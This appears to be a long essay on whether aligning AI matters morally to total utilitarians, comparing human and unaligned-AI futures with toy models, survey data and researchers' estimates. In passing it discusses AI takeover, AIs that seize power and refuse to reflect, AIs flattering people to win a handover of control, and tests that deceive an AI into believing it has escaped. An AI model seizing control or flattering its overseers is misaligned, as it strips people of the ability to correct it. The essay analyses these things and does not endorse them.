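The two civilisations are nearly equal in relative terms only when k is 10 and ordinary activity has some value, good or bad. If the workers feel nothing, the human future is ten times as good as the AI future whatever k is. So the argument from incidental value works only if the workers are conscious and deliberate effort has only a modest advantage.

If k is small, the comparison is also easy to reverse. When k is 10, AIs whose ordinary activity was worth 1.1 instead of 1 would score 1.11, against 1.09 for the humans. When k is 1,000, the AIs' ordinary activity would have to be worth ten times as much as the humans' to draw level. AIs could also draw level by devoting another 0.9% of their resources to their own bliss. If they produced it as efficiently as an altruist would, they would match the humans' score of 10.99. Humans might seek bliss too, and we would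 have to add that to their share.

Nobody knows how large k is. It could be 1,000, for example, if a worker fell short of a mind designed for joy by a factor of ten in each of three ways: it used only a tenth of its computing power for anything it felt, its bad moments cancelled nine-tenths of its pleasure, and it felt what remained a tenth as intensely as a mind could. For k to be as low as 10, only one of these losses could apply, or each would have to be much smaller. That seems less likely to me than a large k if minds can vary widely, but there may be a limit to how intense happiness can get.

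The survey by Caviola and Saad is slight evidence for a smaller figure. Most participants doubted that "super-beneficiaries", digital minds that could fare over 1,000 times better or worse than a human, would contribute much to total welfare within ten years of the first digital mind. But ten years is a very short period when the question concerns a future spanning galaxies, and a mind with a thousand times the capacity for welfare might also use a thousand times the computing power.

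Good intentions may not be enough to achieve a high density either. Greenblatt guessed that two agents who both wanted to create good experiences could disagree so much about what is best that one's work would easily be 100 times less valuable by the other's standards. If the ideals of the AIs in the model are that far from yours, their deliberate effort is worth 10 per unit instead of 1,000, and their score falls from 2.00 to 1.01. The humans' score would fall from 10.99 to 1.09 if their ideals were equally far from yours.

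### Happiness or satisfied preferences

Preference utilitarians may see much more value in an AI civilisation than hedonistic utilitarians do. In *Carl Shulman on the moral status of current and future AI systems*, the researcher Carl Shulman puts less weight on whether AIs are conscious than on whether they have desires, preferences and interests. Some philosophers hold that a being with goals of its own can matter morally even if it feels nothing. Most participants in Caviola and Saad's survey doubted that a computer system could have welfare without experience, but Caviola and Saad thought the participants might have overlooked some of the arguments.

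Hedonistic and preference utilitarianism usually agree about what is good for humans. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Hedonistic vs. Preference Utilitarianism* estimates that its author's selfish preferences match what would make him happiest perhaps 90% of the time. An exception is someone who would refuse to enter a machine that gave them blissful experiences. With AIs, disagreement could be the norm. A galaxy of unconscious AIs that want paperclips and get them is worth nothing to a hedonistic utilitarian, but might be worth a great deal to a preference utilitarian.

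How much value an AI's satisfied preferences would have depends on which preferences count. Some versions of the desire-satisfaction view of welfare count only desires about one's own life. On those versions, satisfying an AI's desire for more paperclips wouldn't make the AI better off, because the desire isn't about the AI. If every desire counts, the value also depends on how many AIs have desires. A single AI that turned the universe into paperclips would be one satisfied agent, and it would have no reason to create more agents than the job required.

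Greenblatt's argument about density also applies to preferences. Someone who wanted to satisfy as many preferences as possible could design vast numbers of minds whose preferences take almost no resources to satisfy, and would satisfy far more of them with one star's resources than a paperclip maker would. So although preference utilitarianism removes the doubt about consciousness, an AI civilisation could still achieve only a small part of the possible value.

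### If alignment wrongs the AIs

If AIs matter morally, people may mistreat them while making them safe. In *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, Bradley and Saad (2024) argue that aligning such AIs is likely to involve serious wrongs, including destroying them, deceiving them and making them suffer. They count an AI as meriting moral consideration if there is a non-negligible chance that it has interests, so their argument doesn't require proof that it is conscious.

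The main example is Emma, an imaginary simulation of a human brain, which a company builds in the 2080s from scans of thousands of volunteers. Her mind is incoherent at first, and she spends the equivalent of a very long time in states like dreams or psychosis while engineers adjust her. Once she can think clearly, the company tests her by making her believe that she has escaped into the real world, where she seems to have chances to copy herself, change her goals or kill her enemies. Whenever she makes the wrong choice, the company erases her memory, alters her mind and tests her again. It regularly erases her memory even when she behaves well, so that she can't form a plan against it.

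Most people would think it monstrous to treat a human like this. Yet developers already use such methods, and for good reasons. For example, they place an AI in a false situation to see what it does. Bradley and Saad want developers to delay creating AIs that merit moral consideration until developers can align these AIs without wronging them. They don't conclude that people should build wholly unaligned AIs, or that ethical alignment is impossible.

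For a total utilitarian, the harm done during alignment is small compared with the long-run future. A million years of misery equals about 12,500 human lifetimes of 80 years. If a billion copies of Emma each went through it, their misery would total about 10¹³ lifetimes, a terrible amount of suffering but a tiny fraction of Bostrom's 10³⁸ minds living at once. This comparison is irrelevant to someone who thinks it is wrong to treat a person this way whatever the benefits.

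The harm also isn't a clear reason to prefer unaligned AI. An AI that turns out unaligned has probably been through much the same training and testing. Companies would probably train and test their AIs even without alignment research, so abandoning it wouldn't spare the AIs. Successful alignment could even lead people to treat AIs more kindly. Some participants in the survey by Caviola and Saad suggested that people would have less need to coerce AIs that were already aligned, though others feared that safety measures such as monitoring and shutdown would harm them.

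The larger danger is that mistreatment becomes permanent. Suppose people with aligned AI keep conscious workers whose lives are worth −1 per unit of resources, while unaligned AIs live contented lives worth +1. If deliberate effort is worth 1,000 per unit, the human future still scores higher, at 9.01 against 2.00. If it is worth only 10, the human future scores −0.89 and the AI future 1.01, so alignment does great harm. The argument from incidental value needs deliberate effort to be worth little per unit to conclude that alignment is neutral, but in that case the treatment of ordinary workers determines which future is better.

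People might not notice the problem. Caviola reports in Down To Earth that when he and a colleague asked 1,202 Americans whether future AI could ever become conscious, 45% considered it impossible and 23% thought it possible. The experts Caviola and Saad surveyed also expected the public to underestimate how well or badly digital minds' lives could go. But people who control aligned AIs could ask developers to make digital workers that enjoy their work, or that feel nothing, and either change would remove the negative welfare. They would need to care enough to ask, and to pay more if miserable workers were cheaper.

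## What people would do with aligned AI

In 2023 Barnett predicted that if people solved alignment, they would use their AIs mainly to increase their own consumption. He argued that aligned AI would in effect make its owners much richer, so he looked at how people already spend money. In the 2019 figures he used, the median American household put only 3.1% of its spending toward gifts and charity, and most of the rest toward things like housing and cars. People are many times richer than their ancestors, but it isn't obvious to him that they give away a larger share of their income.

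This consumption may harm other beings. Most people eat meat, even though many admit in private that they dislike causing animals to suffer. Barnett thinks something similar could happen with aligned AI if the ability to suffer made AIs more productive or easier to train, which he considers at least somewhat likely.

### Wild nature and small populations

Barnett also points to common preferences that conflict with total utilitarianism. Most people want to protect wild places, so they wouldn't let anyone cover a nature reserve with data centres, even if they could hold an immense number of happy AIs. People also seem to prefer a small, rich population to a large, poorer one. Birth rates are falling around the world, and as far as Barnett knows, no country has tried the extreme measures that a strict utilitarian might recommend, such as forcing people to have children or letting parents profit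 from their children's labour. People who do have children usually do so because they want a family, not to add happiness to the world. He expects people to settle other star systems for a similarly ordinary reason, to get a return on their investment.

Caviola and Greene, in *Moral Psychology and Utilitarianism*, likewise discuss how human moral psychology and behaviour depart from what utilitarianism prescribes. But Barnett's examples are weaker evidence about distant galaxies than about Earth. Earth's wild land is a negligible part of the resources in question, so people could protect all of it and still leave room for nearly all the minds a utilitarian could want. They would have to set aside much more if they also wanted to keep other planets wild. And a person who refuses to force anyone to have children may simply object to the force, which wouldn't be needed to create digital minds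 because they wouldn't need parents.

### What people say they want

*Population ethical intuitions* (Caviola, Althaus and colleagues, 2022) reports nine online experiments, with 5,776 participants, on how Americans judge populations. In one, 157 people imagined a world of a million people whose lives were exactly neutral, then rated how adding one person would change the world's value, from 1 (much worse) to 7 (much better). Adding an extremely happy person scored 5.06, and adding an extremely unhappy one scored 3.08. Like total utilitarians, the participants thought it was good to create a happy person.

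But they didn't want to keep creating happy people indefinitely. In another experiment, 789 people chose between civilisations that differed only in size. For about half of them, the civilisations were full of happy people, and for the rest, unhappy people. Each civilisation would last for millions of years and have several Earth-like planets and plenty of resources. The scores run from 1 (a strong preference for the smaller population) to 7 (a strong preference for the larger), with 4 as the midpoint.

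| Sizes compared | Everyone happy | Everyone unhappy |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 or 10,000 | 5.12 | 3.04 |
| 1 million or 10 million | 4.33 | 2.56 |
| 1 billion or 10 billion | 3.71 | 2.32 |

Participants preferred ten thousand happy people to one thousand, but they slightly preferred one billion to ten billion. Their median ideal for a happy civilisation was 1.5 million people. Bostrom's supercluster could support nearly 10³² times as many minds. The comparison is a little unfair because the instructions didn't specify whether other civilisations existed. Several participants also worried about crowding, although the instructions ruled it out.

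People also care about the average. In an experiment by Caviola and colleagues with 825 participants, one choice was between 4,000 people with a happiness of 60 out of 100 and 6,000 people with a happiness of 40. Both populations have a total happiness of 240,000, so a total utilitarian would be indifferent, but participants clearly preferred the smaller, happier one. Only 47% of participants realised that the totals were equal, but the result was the same when the researchers left out everyone who had made a mistake about the averages or totals.

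All this supports Barnett's view that most people don't want what total utilitarians want. But when Caviola and colleagues prompted participants to reflect, they preferred the population with the better total more strongly. A short prompt in an online survey is weak evidence about what people would think after centuries, though the shift is in the direction Barnett's critics would hope for.

Americans also seem more interested in living longer than in spreading through space. In the polls described in the LessWrong post *my hobby running deranged surveys*, 66% said they would choose to live forever in perfect health, while 37% favoured making other planets habitable, 16% opposed it, and nearly half were undecided.

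Wording strongly affects the answers to such questions. In one poll, 51% thought the world would be better if everyone could work on whatever they liked and still live well, with robots doing the rest. When a new version specified that the goods came from magic and that nobody lost anything, support fell to 38%. The polls had only 200 to 500 respondents each, so chance could easily move a result by four to seven percentage points.

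We should be even more careful about using present attitudes to predict how people will treat digital minds. Someone who thinks AI can never be conscious, as many of the Americans in Caviola's survey did, has no moral reason to fill a galaxy with happy AIs. They might want to if they changed their mind about AI consciousness, even if their values stayed the same.

### Would great wealth make people generous?

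One commenter suggested to Barnett that once everyone was vastly richer, people would easily satisfy their selfish desires, and most consumption would then go toward moral aims that can always absorb more resources. Barnett thought it very unclear whether people can ever satisfy their selfish desires.

A simple model shows why the commenter could be right. Suppose that each doubling of what a person spends on themselves gives them the same extra satisfaction, while every dollar they give away is equally satisfying. They will spend on themselves until another dollar of it would satisfy them no more than giving that dollar away. If that happens at $10 million a year, someone with $1 million a year gives nothing, someone with $20 million gives half, and someone with $1 billion gives 99%. The owner of a galaxy would give away practically all of it, even if they had only a weak wish to help others.

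In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this reasoning but point out that the hardest desire to satisfy might not be altruistic. Some people might collect galaxies for the sake of owning them, or want more galaxy-sized works of art than a rival has. In the model, a person who always valued keeping a galaxy slightly more than giving it away would give none away.

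MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the world's billionaires own about $16 trillion. At a 5% return, that would earn $800 billion a year, and billionaires give away about 6% of that, or $50 billion. This figure could understate their generosity, since some may plan to give much more later. Still, it gives little reason to think that people become altruistic once they can buy everything they want.

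Some unlimited selfish desires would still create value. Another of Forethought's examples is a person who wants 2,000 blissful copies of themselves twice as much as they want 1,000. This person would create far more value than someone who only wanted to own empty galaxies. So even if Barnett is right that people will mostly consume, the future could go very well or very badly depending on what they consume.

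Altruists might also come to own more of the world because they are patient. People who care about future generations have a reason to save money that others would spend. If altruists start with 1% of all wealth, and their wealth grows 1% faster each year than everyone else's, they will own half of it after about 460 years. But patient people aren't always altruists, and people may have divided up the galaxies long before then.

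### Would people agree after long reflection?

Greenblatt thinks preferences will change far more in the next 10 million years than they did in the last 2,000, as people become much smarter and have more time to think, so he doesn't expect people in the distant future to want what consumers want now. He predicts that thoughtful people would come to agree much more than they do today, and that many would end up with roughly utilitarian views similar to his own. Many intuitions that conflict with utilitarianism might turn out to be biases. He isn't very confident about this, but he expects less agreement with AIs, because current training methods may give them complicated, specific values that leave out things he cares about.

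He also thinks selfishness cancels out of the comparison, because it could affect humans and AIs equally. In his view, we should then compare the thoughtful altruists in each group.

If humans and AIs are equally selfish, selfishness doesn't change the ratio between the values of their two futures, but it shrinks the difference, which determines how much good alignment does. Suppose altruistic humans achieve 50% of the possible value with the resources they control, and altruistic AIs achieve 10%. If everyone is an altruist, the human future is better by 40 percentage points. If 99% of resources in both futures go to selfish uses that create no value, the human future achieves 0.5% and the AI future 0.1%. The human future is still five times as good, but alignment now gains only 0.4 percentage points. If AIs used only 90% of their resources selfishly while humans still used 99%, the AI future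 would achieve 1%, more than the human future's 0.5%.

Barnett doubts that reflection would lead people to the same values. He doesn't believe in objective moral truths, and he thinks there are a vast number of ways to reflect, most of which would lead to different conclusions. If people did all reach the same view, he sees no reason why AIs couldn't reach it too. In his view, someone willing to let future humans do their moral thinking for them should perhaps be willing to let AIs do it. Greenblatt replied that he would certainly be happy if AIs reached the same conclusions, but he felt less good about this the more the result depended on where they started.

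MacAskill and Moorhouse share many of Barnett's doubts. They think it unlikely that most people with power would come to hold the correct moral view and care enough to act on it, even if nothing prevented them from reflecting. People with different moral views agree today that health and wealth are valuable, partly because these help with almost any goal. Better technology would let everyone pursue exactly what they wanted, and their views might then diverge. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare people today to walkers who have each gone ten metres from the same spot. The walkers are bound to be close together now, but might be very far apart after a hundred miles.

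Superintelligent advisers wouldn't necessarily help. Politicians usually choose advisers who share their outlook, and people might do the same with AIs. Even an honest adviser might have little influence. For example, you would probably still buy your partner a birthday present even if an AI told you that, after countless years of moral thought, you would see no reason to favour your partner over a stranger.

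If there are objective moral truths, they may be so strange that people who learn them don't want to act on them. If there are none, it's hard to see what would bring people with different starting points to the same view. Past moral progress is also a poor guide, because it often happened when mistreated people protested. Chickens can't protest, and neither could digital workers designed never to complain.

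Convergence bears on alignment in different ways depending on who agrees with whom:

| After good reflection | What this means for alignment |
|---|---|
| Hardly anyone agrees | Most humans would miss your ideal, as AIs would |
| Humans agree with each other, but AIs don't agree with them | Human control is much better |
| Many humans and AIs agree | AIs that reflect might do about as well |

Greenblatt's argument depends on something like the middle row. MacAskill and Moorhouse think their arguments make that row less plausible, because the preferences humans share are too vague to lead everyone to the same narrow target. Something outside human nature would have to lead them there, such as the strength of the arguments for the correct view, and AIs could respond to those arguments too.

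This is a serious problem for anyone who relies on reflection to show that alignment matters, but it isn't decisive. An AI that had seized power to pursue a fixed goal might refuse to reflect, or might not care about the result. Humans could refuse too, but there would be many of them, and a few who cared might be enough.

### How a minority could get most of what it wants

MacAskill and Moorhouse think trade is the most likely route to a future close to the best possible one. They imagine a multi-millionaire who wants every known Roman coin with a portrait of Julius Caesar. He owns only a tiny share of the world's wealth, but he can buy most of the coins because their owners would rather have his money. Similarly, people who care about distant galaxies might be able to trade for nearly all of them if hardly anyone else wants them.

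Suppose a majority controls 99% of the Milky Way and 99% of 10,000 other galaxies, and a minority of total utilitarians controls the rest. The utilitarians value every galaxy equally, at 1 unit each. The majority mainly wants a pleasant life near home, so it values the whole Milky Way at 100 units and all the other galaxies combined at only 0.5 units.

Without trade, the majority gets 99 units from its share of the Milky Way and 0.495 from its other galaxies, or 99.495 in total. The utilitarians get about 100, which is 1% of what they could get from owning everything. Both groups gain if the utilitarians give up their part of the Milky Way in return for all the other galaxies. The majority's total rises to 100, and the utilitarians' rises to 10,000, which is almost everything they wanted.

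The result depends on how much the majority values the other galaxies. The utilitarians have only 1 unit's worth of the Milky Way to sell, so they can't buy galaxies that the majority values at more than 1 unit in total.

| Majority's value for all the other galaxies | Utilitarians' share of their ideal before trade | Largest share after trade |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 units | 1% | almost 100% |
| 5 units | 1% | 21% |
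| 1,000,000 units, or 100 per galaxy | 1% | 1% |

In the last row, the majority values every galaxy as much as the Milky Way, so neither group has anything to gain from a swap. This is why the galaxy collectors matter, since they would compete with utilitarians for the resources that everyone else was willing to sell.

MacAskill and Moorhouse roughly guess that altruists will be about ten times as common among people with unlimited desires as among people in general. If one person in a thousand is an altruist, then altruists would make up one in a hundred of the people with unlimited desires. If that group bought all the distant galaxies and divided them equally among its members, the altruists would get about 1% of them, and would still have to agree among themselves on what to do with their share.

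Groups can also share resources instead of dividing them. People who value only bliss and people who value wisdom might create one society whose members are both blissful and wise. This works less well when each group has a very specific idea of the best life. Two groups that both value worship but disagree about which god to worship may have less to offer each other than either has to offer someone who cares mostly about the environment.

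With trade, a view's influence depends less on how many people hold it and more on whether anyone does. In Shah's toy model, your value has a weight of 0.001 among humans, and there is a probability p that an unaligned AI holds it at all. If p is 0.5 and an AI that holds the value also gives it a weight of 0.001, the expected weights are 0.001 for humans and 0.0005 for the AI, a difference of 0.0005. If trade lets any view that somebody holds achieve 90% of its ideal, among AIs as well as humans, the expected values become 0.9 and 0.45, and the difference is 900 times as large. So if trade works this well, alignment can matter a great deal even though few people are utilitarians, unless utilitarian aims are almost certain to exist among the AIs too.

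A minority can trade only if it owns something and others respect its property. A single AI or human dictator that had seized everything would not need to buy anything from utilitarians. In a democracy, a majority could ban uses of space that only a minority values. Superintelligent AIs might make trade easier by finding good bargains and enforcing contracts, but people would have to set up the rules before the most important decisions were final.

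### Threats

People can also gain resources by threatening to make things worse. If Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, she can threaten to mistreat many of them unless he gives her what she wants. Bob loses whether he gives in or not. MacAskill and Moorhouse worry that people with good values would be less willing to make threats, and so might lose much of what they own through extortion.

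If people carried out even a few threats, they could ruin an otherwise excellent future. Say the utilitarians in the example have 10,000 happy galaxies, and somebody carries out a threat by filling 1% of them with misery. If a miserable galaxy is as bad as a happy one is good, the total falls from 10,000 to 9,800. If it is 100 times as bad, because misery is easier to produce or because suffering counts for more, the total is 9,900 − 10,000, or −100, which is worse than an empty universe.

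Such a threat works only on someone who cares about suffering, so a universe run by one indifferent AI might avoid the problem. But if people could prevent these threats, that would be a poor reason to prefer the AI. Nobody knows how hard prevention would be. MacAskill and Moorhouse haven't studied the question closely, and they note that researchers hesitate to publish on it because wider knowledge could make threats more likely. They think people should try hard to prevent threats even if that requires large sacrifices, but they aren't sure all groups would accept a legal system that did so.

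### Keeping the choice open

One reader of Barnett's essay on unaligned AI argued that total utilitarians should support alignment even if they think it is roughly neutral, because it preserves option value. If people stay in control, they can still let AIs with other values spread through space if they later discover that those AIs would create a better future, whereas people can't take control back once an unaligned AI has it.

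Barnett replied that this gives the values of the human species a special status that he finds arbitrary. He also repeated that the present generation will be replaced in any case, so delaying AI isn't neutral. This is a better objection to delay than to alignment, since people could build aligned AI without waiting and still decide later whether to hand over control. Greenblatt, trying to clarify Barnett's view, said that this option is valuable to you only if the people in control would see things somewhat as you do and make reasonable choices.

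Suppose the best possible future is worth 1 and a future run by people is worth 0.2. A future run by unaligned AIs has a 40% chance of being worth 0.5 and a 60% chance of being worth nothing, so its expected value is also 0.2, and alignment seems to make no difference. But if people keep control, find out whether their AIs would produce the future worth 0.5, and hand over control only if they would, the expected value is 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.32.

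Real people might not choose so well. Let q be the chance that they hand over control when the AIs would do better, and e the chance that they hand it over when the AIs would do worse. The expected value of keeping the choice open is then

0.2 + 0.12 × (q − e).

If people are no more likely to hand over to good AIs than to bad ones, the option is worth nothing. If they hand over to bad ones more often, perhaps because those AIs are better at flattering them, it does harm. The option also loses value if people might lock in the future before they know enough to choose. If there is a 50% chance of that, and people would never hand over to bad AIs but would hand over to good ones only 10% of the time, the gain is 0.5 × 0.12 × 0.1, or 0.006. That would break an exact tie, but it is only a twentieth of the 0.12 gained by choosing perfectly.

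People today don't seem eager to hand control to AI. In *my hobby running deranged surveys*, only 6% of Americans thought building superintelligent AI was a good idea, and 75% thought it was a bad one. But the respondents were probably thinking about the danger to themselves and their families, which is a good reason to oppose a reckless handover now. They might feel differently about giving safe, well-understood AIs some galaxies that nobody else wanted.

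It could therefore be enough for a total utilitarian if most people were content with the Milky Way and willing to sell or give away the rest of the universe. They wouldn't need to become utilitarians, or even think the AIs' future would be better. Barnett's selfish consumers might agree to that if they can satisfy their desires close to home, but not if they also want to own other galaxies.

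## How large a difference people estimate, and how far the estimates can be trusted

Only a few people have put numbers on how well unaligned AIs would do. In 2018, Christiano said that, if forced to guess, he would expect an unaligned AI to recover 25% of the value that people would lose by failing to align it. He added that more thought might bring the figure down to zero or raise it above 90%.

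Greenblatt thinks total utilitarians should want to stop unaligned AIs from controlling the universe's resources. In an online exchange with Barnett before the 2024 essay, he guessed that AIs that seized power might achieve 10–30% as much value as people would, and aliens 50–90% as much. In the comments under *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, he used a different baseline, a future shaped by what he himself would want after long reflection. He guessed that a future left to other people would be 5–20% as valuable as that, and one left to unaligned AI 1–5% as valuable.

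In the first exchange, Barnett scored the outcomes by his own values, which aren't purely utilitarian. He gave aligned AI 100 and unaligned AI 15 if built immediately, and 50 and 25 if built after a century's wait. The score for aligned AI halves because he cares a great deal about the people and communities that exist now, and most of them will be gone in a hundred years. The century scores, in which unaligned AI is half as good as aligned AI, are therefore a better guide to his view of the long-run future. He said he hadn't thought much about the exact numbers.

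Soares (2022), in *Superintelligent AI is necessary for an amazing future, but far from sufficient*, gave probabilities for different kinds of future instead of a single value. Rob Bensinger, who put the essay together from Soares's draft and their conversations, asked him to use these categories:

- Strong utopia: at least 95% of the possible value.
- Weak utopia: less than that, but at least as good as filling the reachable universe with glorious human civilisations in which far fewer bad things happen for no reason.
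- Pretty good: at least as good as filling it with lives like those of fairly happy people in 2022.
- Meh: worse than that, but no worse than an empty universe. It can be conscious or unconscious, depending on whether there is much experience in it.
- Weak dystopia: worse than an empty universe.
- Strong dystopia: about as bad as physics allows.

Soares gave odds, which come to roughly these percentages. He thought a strong dystopia very unlikely in every case.

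| Who shapes the future | Strong utopia | Weak utopia | Pretty good | Conscious meh | Unconscious meh | Weak dystopia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People with fully aligned superintelligence | almost 100 | ~0 | ~0 | ~0 | ~0 | ~0 |
| People who never build superintelligence | 3 | 15 | 21 | 15 | 42 | 3 |
| Random aliens with aligned superintelligence | 1 | 1 | 43 | 22 | 27 | 5 |
| Misaligned superintelligence | ~0 | ~0 | ~0 | 10 | 90 | ~0 |

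The first row of Soares's table is close to true by definition, because Soares uses "fully aligned" to mean that people have solved every problem in aiming a superintelligence at what they would ideally want. As one reader objected, this amounts to asking how likely a good outcome is if you have a machine that produces good outcomes. An AI that does what its users actually want might instead help them own a galaxy or keep space empty. The table has no row for that case, although most of the dispute with Barnett is about it.

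*Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* is even less precise. It predicts that a takeover by misaligned AI would probably make the future much less good even if it didn't kill everyone, but doesn't estimate the size of the loss.

### The guesses on one scale

To compare the guesses, we can score the future under human control at 100 and extinction at 0. Gambles like Forethought's coin toss give these scores a meaning. If unaligned AI scores 25, getting it for certain is as good as a gamble with a 25% chance of human control and a 75% chance of extinction. Readers who would refuse that gamble, but accept it if the chance of human control were 50%, think unaligned AI is worth between 25 and 50.

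In Greenblatt's second set of guesses, people would achieve between a twentieth and a fifth of the value of his ideal future, or 5–20%, and unaligned AI would achieve 1–5%. If we compare the two high figures and the two low figures, human control is worth four to five times as much as unaligned AI, which gives unaligned AI a score of 20–25. Greenblatt presumably meant the figures to be paired this way, because both depend on how hard his ideal is to satisfy. If they aren't paired, the ratio could be anything from 1 to 20.

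By the basic formula, each extra percentage point of alignment gains a hundredth of the gap between the two scores.

| Guess | Score of unaligned AI, if human control is 100 | Gain from one more percentage point of alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano's best guess | 25 | 0.75 |
| Christiano's range | 0 to over 90 | 1 to less than 0.1 |
| Greenblatt, first exchange | 10–30 | 0.7–0.9 |
| Greenblatt, second exchange | 20–25 | 0.75–0.8 |
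| Barnett, AI built now | 15 | 0.85 |
| Barnett, AI built in a century | 50 | 0.5 |
| Soares, if people would aim at the ideal | close to 0 | about 1 |

Christiano is far more hopeful about unaligned AI than Soares is, but replacing Soares's figure with Christiano's best guess lowers the gain from alignment by only a quarter. Unaligned AI would have to score close to 100 for alignment to make little difference, and only the top of Christiano's range is near that.

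The guesses differ much more about the absolute size of the gain. On Greenblatt's figures, raising the chance of alignment by one percentage point adds between 0.04% and 0.15% of the value of his ideal future. On Soares's, it adds about 1% of the value of the best future. The size of the gain matters when we compare alignment with other work. Suppose there is a 50% chance of alignment, and people would achieve 5% of the ideal if AI is aligned, while unaligned AI would achieve 1%. Raising the 5% to 6% would add half a percentage point of the ideal, about the same as raising the chance of alignment by 12 or 13 points.

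The apparent agreement in the table is weak evidence, because the guesses are neither careful nor independent. Greenblatt said he had spent perhaps one day thinking about the question, and that the people whose judgement he would trust had probably spent less than three working years on it in total. Soares warned that his probabilities were rough, unstable and off the cuff. Greenblatt also recommended Christiano's essay as the best work on the subject, so it isn't surprising that their numbers are close.

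Greenblatt and Soares also seem to have given AI low scores for different reasons, because they disagree about aliens. Greenblatt gave aliens 50–90%, partly because they would be in much the same position as us, so he thinks we should be fairly content to swap places with them. He also puts less weight on any of his values that seem to depend on accidents of evolution. Soares suspects that aliens would do orders of magnitude worse than people who never built superintelligence but were left alone. He gives such people an 82% chance of at least a weak utopia, compared with about 2% for the aliens. If two people differ this much about how well an evolved mind would do, at least one of them has a poor understanding of how values carry over from one kind of mind to another, so we should trust both of them less about AI.

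Christiano's wide range also deserves more attention than his best guess. If he expects further thought to leave him at either 0% or 90%, he must give 90% a chance of about 28% to average 25%. At 90%, he would conclude that alignment is worth a tenth of what it would be worth if unaligned AIs created nothing of value. This helps explain why he thought that working out which AIs would make good successors might be the highest-impact question in moral philosophy.

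### When a few futures hold most of the value

A single score is an average over many possible futures, and a few of them may account for nearly all of the score. Suppose a typical future is worth 1 unit whoever is in charge, but the best futures are worth 10,000.

| | Human control | Unaligned AI |
|---|---|---|
| Value of a typical future | 1 | 1 |
| Value of the best futures | 10,000 | 10,000 |
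| Chance of one of the best futures | 2% | 1% |
| Average value | about 201 | about 101 |

Someone who looked at ten random futures of each kind would most likely see no difference between them. But human control is worth twice as much on average, entirely because it makes a best future one percentage point more likely. Human control would still be worth twice as much if both had a 1% chance of a best future and people's best futures were worth 20,000.

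Making the typical AI future fifty times as good would raise the AI average only to about 150. Raising the AIs' chance of a best future from 1% to 3% would bring the average to about 301 and reverse the conclusion. Nobody can predict what a civilisation will do with billions of galaxies well enough to tell a 1% chance from a 3% chance.

If value is distributed like this, we need to know how likely it is that somebody with a great deal of power will set out to create the best possible lives. Evidence about ordinary behaviour, such as most people spending their money on houses and cars or most models disliking tedious tasks, matters mainly for what we can infer from it about the extremes.

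Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes a common, simpler view that outcomes are effectively all-or-nothing and depend on alignment. On that view, a typical aligned future is also one of the best, so its value is close to the average for aligned futures. Soares's first and last rows look like this, but nearly all the value of misaligned AI could be in a cell that reads "~0", which he wrote for any probability above zero but below 0.5%. If a conscious meh future is worth at most a thousandth of the best possible future, the 10% chance of one adds at most 0.0001 to the value of misaligned AI. A chance of a strong utopia just under 0.5% would add about 0.005, or fifty times as much.

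The best futures could be far more than 10,000 times better than ordinary ones. On Bostrom's figures, a star could support either ten billion biological humans or 10²⁵ simulated minds, which is 10¹⁵ times as many. If all these lives are equally good, an extra one-in-a-trillion chance of the simulated minds is worth a thousand times as much as the certainty of the biological humans.

One writer on the Effective Altruism Forum used a similar ratio to argue that utilitarians should care above all about the chance that an AI will be fully utilitarian. A reader replied that an AI could instead devote half the universe to utilitarian aims and half to something else. That future would be half as good as the perfect one, but developers might be much more than twice as likely to build such an AI, since it would satisfy more people. The writer agreed and concluded that utilitarians should focus on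 the expected weight of utilitarianism among the AI's values. Another reader doubted that a superintelligence would divide its resources this way.

If compromises like this are likely, we can estimate more of the future's value without guessing at one-in-a-trillion chances. Suppose utilitarians get a tenth of the resources in half of the futures run by humans and in a quarter of those run by unaligned AI, and nothing in the rest. Human control then achieves 5% of the ideal on average, and unaligned AI 2.5%. People could still argue about these numbers, but the argument would be about politics and trade, where there is some evidence.

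The value of alignment also depends on how likely the worst futures are and how bad they would be. Another reader of Soares's essay gave misaligned AI a 30% chance of producing a weak dystopia, partly because developers may train AIs towards targets that mean something to humans but aren't what we really value. If a weak dystopia scores −10 on the scale where human control is 100, and the other futures score 0, unaligned AI averages −3. Each percentage point added to the chance of alignment is then worth 1.03, slightly more than before. If there is also a 0.5% chance of a future that scores −10,000, the average falls to −53 and the gain per point rises to about 1.5. That rise would disappear if people were equally likely to create such a future under human control.

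### Even odds, a lean and no odds at all

Given this uncertainty, Barnett's 2024 decision to suspend judgement looks reasonable. But suspending judgement can mean several things, and they lead to different decisions. Suppose an alignment project will make the long-run future either 100 units better or 100 units worse, and will also do 1 unit of good for people alive today.

| Chance that the project helps in the long run | Average long-run effect | Total, including people alive today |
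|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | +1 |
| 60% | +20 | +21 |
| Anywhere from 40% to 70% | −20 to +40 | −19 to +41 |

Someone who gives even odds should be willing to give up at most 1 unit for the project. Someone who leans 60–40 in its favor should be willing to give up as many as 21, so even a slight lean matters a lot when the stakes are high. The possible harm would have to be about one and a half times as large as the possible benefit to cancel out that lean.

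Barnett puts the chance that alignment does harm at close to 40%. If alignment helps in all the other cases, the second row of the table applies, and his estimate is a reason for a total utilitarian to support alignment unless the harms would be larger than the benefits.

Someone in the third row refuses to choose a single probability, so they can't say whether the project does more good than harm. Adding a benefit to living people doesn't settle the matter, because the total still ranges from below zero to above it. If they thought the odds were even, any small consideration could decide the issue. Without a single probability, a consideration has to be large enough to move the whole range to one side of zero, which in this example would take more than 20 units.

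The philosopher Hilary Greaves distinguished simple from complex cluelessness in 2016, and the distinction helps to show which row fits. Almost anything we do has enormous consequences that we can't foresee. If you stop to help somebody cross a road, you delay the traffic slightly, which may change who meets whom and which children they have. One of those children could become a tyrant. But the same could happen if you walked on, and you have no reason to think it more likely either way, so you can ignore the possibility. Greaves calls this simple cluelessness. Cluelessness is complex when we have reasons to expect large effects in both directions but no clear way to weigh them.

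The effects of alignment seem to be a case of complex cluelessness, in which there are specific reasons on both sides and they differ too much for us to assume that they cancel out. Human control might go better because people care about one another and some are already utilitarians. But it could also lead to dictatorship, or people could be indifferent to digital minds.

### Choosing without a single probability

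Some philosophers think that a person in this position should have imprecise probabilities, meaning a range instead of one number. They then need a decision rule, and which one they choose can matter as much as the evidence. For example, someone might think people would achieve between 5% and 20% of the ideal, as Greenblatt guessed, but be less sure than he is about unaligned AI and think it would achieve between 0% and 25%.

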